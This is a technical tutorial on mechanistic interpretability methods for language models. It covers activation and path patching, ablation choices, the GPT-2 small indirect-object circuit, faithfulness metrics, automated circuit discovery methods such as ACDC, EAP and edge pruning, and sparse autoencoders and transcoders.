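Much of what the network computes on this sentence, such as that the text is English and that a noun should come next, has nothing to do with choosing between the names. To isolate the choice, researchers pair the original "clean" prompt with a "corrupted" one that differs only in the relevant respect. Both should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

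Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that different pairs reveal different parts of the network. If the names in the clean prompt are Mary, John and John, in that order, the options include these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and where it first appears |
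| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer |
| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | None | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

Components that do the same thing on both prompts won't show up. The second pair, for example, wouldn't reveal a head that only tracks the answer's position. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring and large ones for checking a finished circuit.

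Another method adds random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. This requires no second prompt, but it produces inputs the network never saw in training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on that name. With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the first "John", so the noise had disrupted the mechanism. In a separate experiment on factual questions in a larger model, the effect of the middle MLP layers looked two to five times as large with noise as it did when one subject was swapped for another.

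The choice of which tokens to corrupt also matters. Most of Zhang and Nanda's tests found one of the three copying heads when they corrupted only the second "John", but almost all found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

### Measuring the output

The usual measure for this task is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each one adds roughly a fixed amount to the logit difference. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference, which is what we want when studying only the choice between two names.

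Probability is easier to understand than logit difference, but equal changes in logit difference can change it by very different amounts. If Mary and John were the only possible answers, a component that raises the logit difference by 2 would raise Mary's probability from 0.27 to 0.73 if the difference started at −1, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if it started at 4. Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. With one kind of corrupted prompt, the original answer's probability was already down to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and Zhang and Nanda detected only one of two known heads that do this. With three random names, the probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither. They detected both heads in each case when they used the logit difference.

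Logit difference can mislead because it can rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely. Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A change that breaks the network and makes all tokens equally likely would bring it to 0, which looks like half a recovery. It's worth checking the two logits separately.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full output distributions before and after a change measures any deviation, whether it helps or hurts the right answer, but it also includes changes unrelated to the task. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) combines two measures, using the logit difference at the answer position and KL divergence at the other positions, where an intervention should ideally change little. Accuracy is a poor guide during a search because it only detects a component if changing that component switches the model's answer.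 If ten heads each contribute a little, removing any one of them may leave the accuracy unchanged.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching measures the importance of a component by swapping its value between the two prompts. To corrupt a clean run, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and save the component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
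3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace the component's output with the saved one. Let all later layers recompute, and see how far the logit difference falls.

To restore a corrupted run, one swaps the roles of the prompts. The component's clean output goes into a run on the corrupted prompt, and the question is how much of the clean behaviour returns. The usual score is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

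which is 0 if nothing returns and 1 if everything does. One then repeats the patched run for each component.

Corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, and the two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose the output is max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. If we corrupt a in the clean run, the output is still max(0, 1) = 1, so a looks irrelevant. If we restore a in the corrupted run, the output returns to max(1, 0) = 1, so a looks like the whole mechanism. If the output is min(a, b) instead, corrupting a drops it to 0 and restoring a leaves it at 0, so a looks necessary but not sufficient.

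| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with a corrupted | Corrupted run with a restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two directions agree only in the last row, where the contributions add up. Real networks contain both of the other patterns. Redundant heads behave like the maximum, and a head that needs both an earlier head's output and another input behaves like the minimum. Restoring also favours components near the output, because their values from the clean run already include the results of the earlier components they depend on. Restoring one of them can therefore recover the behaviour while the earlier components remain corrupted.

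### Path patching

Activation patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Suppose B copies A's value and the network outputs A + B. On the clean prompt, A is 1 and the output is 2. On the corrupted prompt, both are 0. Patching A's corrupted value into the clean run lowers the output by 2, but it would do the same if the network output 2B and A affected the output only through B.

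Path patching tells these networks apart by changing A's value only along a chosen route. If we corrupt just the direct path from A to the output, the output falls by 1 in the first network and doesn't change in the second. The method of Wang and colleagues tests the path from a sending head to a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream:

1. Run the network on both prompts and save all the activations.
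2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted prompt. Hold all other heads at their clean values, but let the MLP layers recompute. Record what the receiver would get.
3. Run the clean prompt a last time, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute. The fall in the logit difference measures the importance of the path.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. Swapping the prompts restores a path instead.

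Here too, the two directions find different things. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there recognises the combination. In a corrupted run, it's enough to restore the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes on the right information. If we instead start from a clean run and corrupt every path we don't need, we also have to leave the path from the head to the neuron intact, so this second test identifies the full circuit, while the first identifies only a cross-section of it.

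### Which parts to test

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the nodes of a circuit as neurons, while Wang and colleagues used attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but almost 37,000 neurons, so testing heads is much faster. But a head may have several functions, and patching it changes them all at once. Single neurons are more specific, but the effect of each may be too small to notice. A third option is to use learned features as nodes.

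Specifying token positions makes a circuit more precise. For example, an attention head may matter at the second "John" in a prompt and do nothing relevant elsewhere. Specifying positions only works if each position has the same role in every prompt, which is one reason to use templates.

One also has to decide whether to test nodes or edges. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and three times as many edges between them if queries, keys and values count separately, so testing edges usually calls for an automatic method. Testing only nodes can mislead, because two heads may both matter even if the connection between them does not.

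### What to put in place of a removed value

Ablating a component means removing its contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on the corrupted prompt. Zero is the simplest choice but an arbitrary one. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 6 when the answer is Mary and 4 when it is John, and later layers are adapted to values of about 5. Setting the entry to zero removes both the information about the name and the constant 5, so the network may fail for a reason unrelated to names.

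Replacing the output with its average removes only what varies across the prompts used to compute the average. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. In ordinary task prompts one name is always repeated, so averaging over those would have left that information in place. They also averaged separately for each template, so that they didn't mix outputs at a verb's position with outputs at a noun's.

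An average activation may be a value that the network never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes this argument for using the activation from another prompt instead. That activation is realistic, but it may carry evidence for the wrong answer, in which case inserting it does more than delete information. The result also depends on the chosen pair of prompts, so one should average results over many pairs.

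The right type of ablation depends on the question. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who take that decision for granted. They give the example of a tiny transformer, whose exact program is known, that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge is essential under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced with one from another input, because the two values are identical. An earlier test had marked down three search methods for missing such edges, although the methods used values from other inputs. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit that this kind of ablation requires.

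### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by identifying the names in the sentence, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. They assigned these three steps to 26 attention heads. Each head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
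| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to that token and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
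| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. They first used path patching from every head to the logits, which revealed the name movers and the negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the procedure on those heads' values.

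The S-inhibition heads send two kinds of signal, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The negative values mean that the model gave John the higher logit. The position signal therefore had a larger effect than the name signal.

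Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads made up for the loss, and one of the negative heads even began to help. As in the max(a, b) example, removing the main components made them look unimportant. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly attend to "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random. Similar compensation occurs elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study in which it replaced only about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a component usually still has a detectable effect.

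The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which stayed intact in all the main experiments. Most of them can be removed one at a time without much harm. But removing all except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

Later studies have mostly found the same heads. All the heads of the main classes that Zhang and Nanda detected by activation patching were in the published circuit, though this simpler method missed many of the circuit's other heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a different method and reports "significant but not perfect agreement". The reported number of heads also varies, since the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.

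The evidence for the three-step algorithm is weaker. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, which supports the idea that it relies on repetition. Adding another "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. But when both names appeared twice, an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have had nothing left to output, and the model still chose Mary in about three quarters of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a harder test in which Mary appears three times and John twice, so a model that suppressed the most repeated name would answer John.

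### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If $m$ is the output measure, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.5 for the circuit. The score is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. The score would be 0.83 without subtracting the 0.5, because it would attribute to the circuit a logit difference that the network produces without it.

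Wang and colleagues used the simpler ratio. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the full model's value. They also tested whether the circuit was complete and minimal, and it failed the hardest completeness tests.

The score can fall below 0 or above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.07 and 3.48 for two circuits that process ambiguous sentences. A high score may just mean that the circuit lacks components that work against the answer. Removing the two negative name movers from the indirect object circuit gives it a logit difference of 4.07, or 114% of the full model's, but makes it a less complete description of the network.

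Miller and colleagues showed how much the 87% depends on the method. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Ablating heads at every position, including those where the circuit uses them, gave lower scores. Replacing averages with values from other prompts also lowered the scores, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges.

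A circuit's score also depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages, and the average of the ratios gives substantially higher scores for their circuit.

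A good average score can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 indirect object prompts, and GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name higher on 640 of them. A circuit that always ranked the right name higher would agree with the model on 98.9% of the prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

### Circuits for one prompt and circuits for a task

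The indirect object circuit describes a task, since it is based on average effects over many prompts. A search can also target the circuit that produces the answer to a single prompt. A prompt-level circuit can include components that matter only for that wording, and finding one is no reason to expect the same mechanism elsewhere. A task-level circuit covers more cases but may not describe any one of them accurately. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit's faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

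Part of this variation depends on the form of the prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was consistently more faithful when the answer, Mary, was the second name mentioned ("John and Mary") than when it was the first ("Mary and John"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answers correctly, and finds that the circuits form clusters. The order of the names makes the biggest difference in GPT-2 small, while the wording matters more in Pythia, another family of language models.

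Averaging over clusters of prompts can make a search miss real components. If a head raises the logit difference by 1 with one order of names and lowers it by 1 with the other, its average effect is zero, and a task-level search would leave it out even though it affects every prompt. Searching separately for each order would find it.

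## Scoring and selecting the connections

Wang and colleagues searched for the indirect object circuit by hand. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when the MLP layers are included, so researchers have automated the search. Some methods test the edges one at a time, others use gradients to estimate the importance of every edge, and others use optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

### Testing edges one at a time

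*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts with the full graph and deletes edges from it:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Take the nodes in order from the output back to the input. For each edge entering a node, replace the value on that edge with its corrupted value and run the network on the clean prompts.
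3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. If deleting the edge raises it by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. The algorithm deletes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.13, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.20. Small increases can add up, because each test measures only the increase since the last deletion.

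ACDC needs one forward pass per edge for every prompt. With 100 prompts, that is more than three million runs of GPT-2 small.

The order of the tests can also change which edges ACDC keeps. In the earlier example with the output max(a, b), deleting a's edge first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Deleting b's edge then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested b's edge first, it would keep a's edge instead. Either circuit reproduces the output without showing that the network has a backup.

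One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges included all five types of component in the known circuit. ACDC did worse on the indirect object task. When it used the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers because removing them raises that difference. When it used KL divergence, it found these heads only at very low thresholds.

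### Scoring every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what would happen if we patched each edge, without patching any of them. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, $x_v$ is the input of $v$, and $L$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The first factor is the change patching would make to the edge's value. The second is the gradient on the clean prompt, which measures how strongly $L$ responds to small changes in the input of $v$. If the value changes by (−2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the score is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so EAP predicts that patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 0.7.

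For each prompt, one forward pass gives every component's output, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every component's input. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the gradient at the input of $v$ is the same for every edge that enters there. Scoring each edge then takes one dot product.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP with earlier methods on how well they recovered published circuits. Averaged over the tasks, EAP had the highest AUC, which is the probability that a random edge from the published circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. But people found the published circuits by hand and probably missed some edges, so a method can score lower for finding an edge that matters.

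### When the gradient is zero

A gradient describes only small changes, but patching can make a large one. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), the clean value of a is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the output is flat at a = 3, so the gradient and the EAP score are both 0. If we swap the prompts, the gradient at a = 0 is 1, so EAP gives a score of 3, while the true effect is 1.

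EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka credit to Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. Five equal steps from the corrupted value, 0, to the clean value, 3, give the points 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6. With more steps, the share of points below 1 approaches one third and the score approaches −1.

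Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many edges there are, because EAP-IG moves all the components along the path together. This also changes what it measures. Suppose the output is min(a + b, 1), with both inputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either input alone changes nothing, as with max(a, b), and EAP also gives both inputs a score of 0. When EAP-IG moves both inputs together, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input gets a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, the effect of patching both. EAP-IG can therefore detect redundant components that exact patching of single components misses.

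### A second-order correction

Researchers knew that attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, could be inaccurate. Some had tried to correct for the nonlinearity of the patched component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, which responds nonlinearly to the patch. They compared the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function with the curvature of the final output as a function of that neuron's input. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

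Their correction adds the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure $M$, the estimate becomes

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

The matrix $H$ would be too large to compute, but differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ directly, with one extra backward pass.

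For the function a³, with a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of 2, the true change is 7. The gradient term gives 3 and the second-order term adds 3 more, leaving an error of 1. For larger changes, one can split the path into $K$ steps and correct each one separately. With two steps, the estimate in this example is 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75, so the error falls to 0.25. In general, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. The correction can still fail where the output is flat. At a = 3, min(a, 1) has no slope and no curvature, so a single step gives 0, just like EAP.

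The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The method in the last column interpolates each head separately, unlike EAP-IG.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients per head, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
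| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |

The five-step correction reduces the error in every row, but a lot of error remains on factual questions. On Pythia, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error.

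Zhang and Wang also report that on Pythia the five-step correction beat integrated gradients with 35 steps, using less than a third of the compute. Integrated gradients had a lower error with ten steps (17.3%) than with 35 (18.5%), which makes this result less impressive. In theory, interpolating each head separately should converge to the exact effect, so some of the measured error probably has a cause other than curvature.

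Even a modest correction can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small is one of the previous token heads in the published circuit for the indirect object task. Its true effect on that task was the seventh largest, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

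To flag unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. For head 4.11 this ratio is 1.32. On Pythia, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. They propose correcting only the flagged components, but this saves little computation for a one-step correction because computing the ratio already requires computing the correction. The ratio is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

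### Corrections from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) avoids second derivatives. It reports that, on a single prompt, attribution patching often errs in the same direction for many components. Its method, GUIDED-AP, patches a small sample of components exactly, drawn evenly from those with small and large estimates. It adds the median error of the sample to every estimate it hasn't checked, then spends its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the median is 0.03. The one outlier raises the mean to 0.144, and adding that instead would make most of the estimates less accurate.

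Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer. With 256 exact patches per layer, GUIDED-AP's average error was 17–26% lower than when the same time was spent only on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, it was 14–18% lower. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma, so GUIDED-AP mostly improved the estimates of smaller effects. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

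A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so a correction learned from some prompts can be applied to others. On factual questions, the correction lowered the error in average effects by 75–79%. On indirect-object prompts, it raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models, so it's worth checking a learned correction on a few new prompts before relying on it.

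Other methods change how the gradients are computed. Relevance patching replaces them with other propagation coefficients, GIM changes the gradient of the softmax in attention, and EAP-GP targets flat regions like the one in min(a, 1). Position-aware versions of EAP score an edge separately at each token position, so an effect of +1 at one position doesn't cancel an effect of −1 at another. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. However, GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, and more accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a better circuit. In the example with min(a + b, 1), a perfect estimate of each input's separate effect would be 0, and a circuit based on those estimates would leave out both inputs.

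### From scores to a connected circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the $k$ edges with the highest scores, or all edges above a threshold. This can leave gaps in the circuit. Suppose a signal worth 0.5 travels from the input to A, spreads over ten intermediate components that each pass on 0.05, and recombines at B, which sends it to the output. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the edge into A and the edge out of B, but none of the edges between A and B. B then receives only corrupted values, so the signal doesn't reach the output.

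One remedy is to build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, and then delete any components that no path connects to the input. A small circuit may still miss the signal, because the weak edges between A and B can score lower than edges elsewhere. In ACDC, once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, removing its incoming edges has no effect, so ACDC deletes them too.

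A lower threshold keeps more edges, which usually makes the circuit more faithful but harder to understand. There is no natural cutoff, so it's best to measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes. Even after removing 94% of GPT-2 small's edges, about 1,950 remain. The published indirect object circuit has 1,041 when converted to edges.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the selection as an optimisation problem. Each edge gets a number $z$ between 0 and 1, and the receiving component gets a mixture of the clean and corrupted values:

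$$z\, e_{\text{clean}} + (1 - z)\, e_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts these numbers together to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's, while a constraint forces the circuit to drop a chosen share of the edges. At the end, each $z$ becomes 0 or 1. The network's weights don't change.

Unlike EAP, edge pruning evaluates each edge in the context of all the others. In the example with min(a + b, 1), removing one input doesn't change the output but removing both does, so edge pruning should keep one. Its disadvantage is that every training step needs a forward and a backward pass, and each component needs its own mixture of all earlier outputs, which takes extra memory. The method has still worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, using several graphics processors.

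In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) combine EAP with edge pruning. Their method, HAP, first uses EAP to remove the least promising edges, with a low threshold to avoid losing too many useful ones. It then runs edge pruning on the rest, starting from EAP's scores. They tested HAP on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with 94% of the edges removed, and measured accuracy by comparison with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

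| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

HAP took 46% less time than edge pruning and did almost as well. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, while EAP alone lost some of them when removing 94% of the edges. Gu and colleagues attribute these heads' low scores to the fact that they act through the name movers. But the evidence comes from one task on one small model, and EAP took only four seconds to find a circuit with 90% of the logit difference of edge pruning's circuit.

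### Results on a common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. It measures each method's circuits at ten sizes and computes two summary scores. Suppose a network has three edges that contribute 1.2, −0.8 and 0.6 to the logit difference, for a total of 1. Faithfulness then depends on whether we rank the edges by their signed contribution or by its absolute size:

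| Edges kept | Ranked by signed contribution | Ranked by absolute size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first score, CPR, is the area under the curve for the signed ranking, roughly the average of the middle column, 1.33. Higher is better, so methods score well on CPR when they find the edges that most help the right answer. The second score, CMD, is the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1 under the absolute ranking, which is 0.27 here. Lower is better, so CMD suits a search for a circuit that behaves like the full model, including the parts that work against the answer.

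Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark's public test on six combinations of model and task. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, and ARC-Easy is a set of simple science questions. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect objects | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
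| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect objects | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in every setting. On all three Gemma tasks, however, its CMD was worse, so it was better at finding helpful edges but worse at reproducing the model. The five-step correction beat both methods on both scores in five of the six settings. These results come from the correction's inventors, who corrected each edge separately. That takes far more computation than scoring all the edges together. The comparison didn't include edge pruning or HAP.

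### Choosing a method

The table shows approximately how many passes each method needs for one batch of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one per edge | none |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with $S$ steps | $S$ | $S$ |
| Second-order correction with $K$ steps, for one component | $K$ | $2K$ |
| Edge pruning | one per training step | one per training step |
| HAP | 2, then one per training step | 1, then one per training step |

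Estimating the effects of whole attention heads has little benefit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, since measuring them exactly by patching all 144 heads takes only 144 forward passes per prompt. For edges, EAP-IG is a good first step. Zhang and Wang found that it took 4.9 seconds for 100 examples, compared with 1.6 seconds for EAP. If the aim is a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour closely, HAP or edge pruning is worth the extra half hour or more.

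Testing every edge is infeasible in a model with billions of parameters. Zhang and Wang estimate that interpolating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. For models of this size, they recommend the one-step correction, which took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours per task in their tests. EAP-IG needs less compute because the amount doesn't depend on the number of components, but its results can vary from one sample of prompts to another. With either method, one should then patch the top candidates exactly, along with some lower-ranked ones in case the estimates ranked an important edge too low.

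With a single prompt, estimation errors can't be averaged out over other prompts, but exact patching takes little enough compute to be practical. If there are too many components to patch them all, GUIDED-AP is a reasonable way to rank them, and it took one to two seconds per layer on Gemma-2-9B. It estimates the effect of each component separately, so one still has to run the selected components together to see whether they reproduce the answer.

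## Tracing circuits through learned features

The searches described so far treat attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons as the parts of a circuit. These parts are easy to identify because the architecture defines them, but many do several unrelated jobs. We can infer from a high score for the edge between two heads that something important passes along it, but not what it is. Another approach is to learn a better set of parts from the network's activations and look for circuits among those.

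### Why one neuron has several meanings

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. The features can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. The first neuron then responds to all three features, so we can't tell from its value alone which one is active.

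We can still recover the features from both neurons together. If only the first feature is active, the layer's activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both active, the same calculation gives each of them a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

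A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from data. It is a small network that takes an activation vector $h$ from the language model and tries to reproduce it:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The function $f$ sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's direction. There are often at least 32 times as many features as entries in $h$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and check which output tokens it makes more likely.

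Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are SAE features, for behaviours such as making a verb agree with its subject. A node's weight is the change in the model's performance when that feature is set to zero (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). Marks and colleagues estimated these changes from gradients, much as attribution patching does.

### Transcoders

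An SAE describes the network's state at one point, but it doesn't explain how the MLP layers between two such points work. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer, which lets us calculate how strongly one feature drives another instead of estimating it through the layer's nonlinear neurons.

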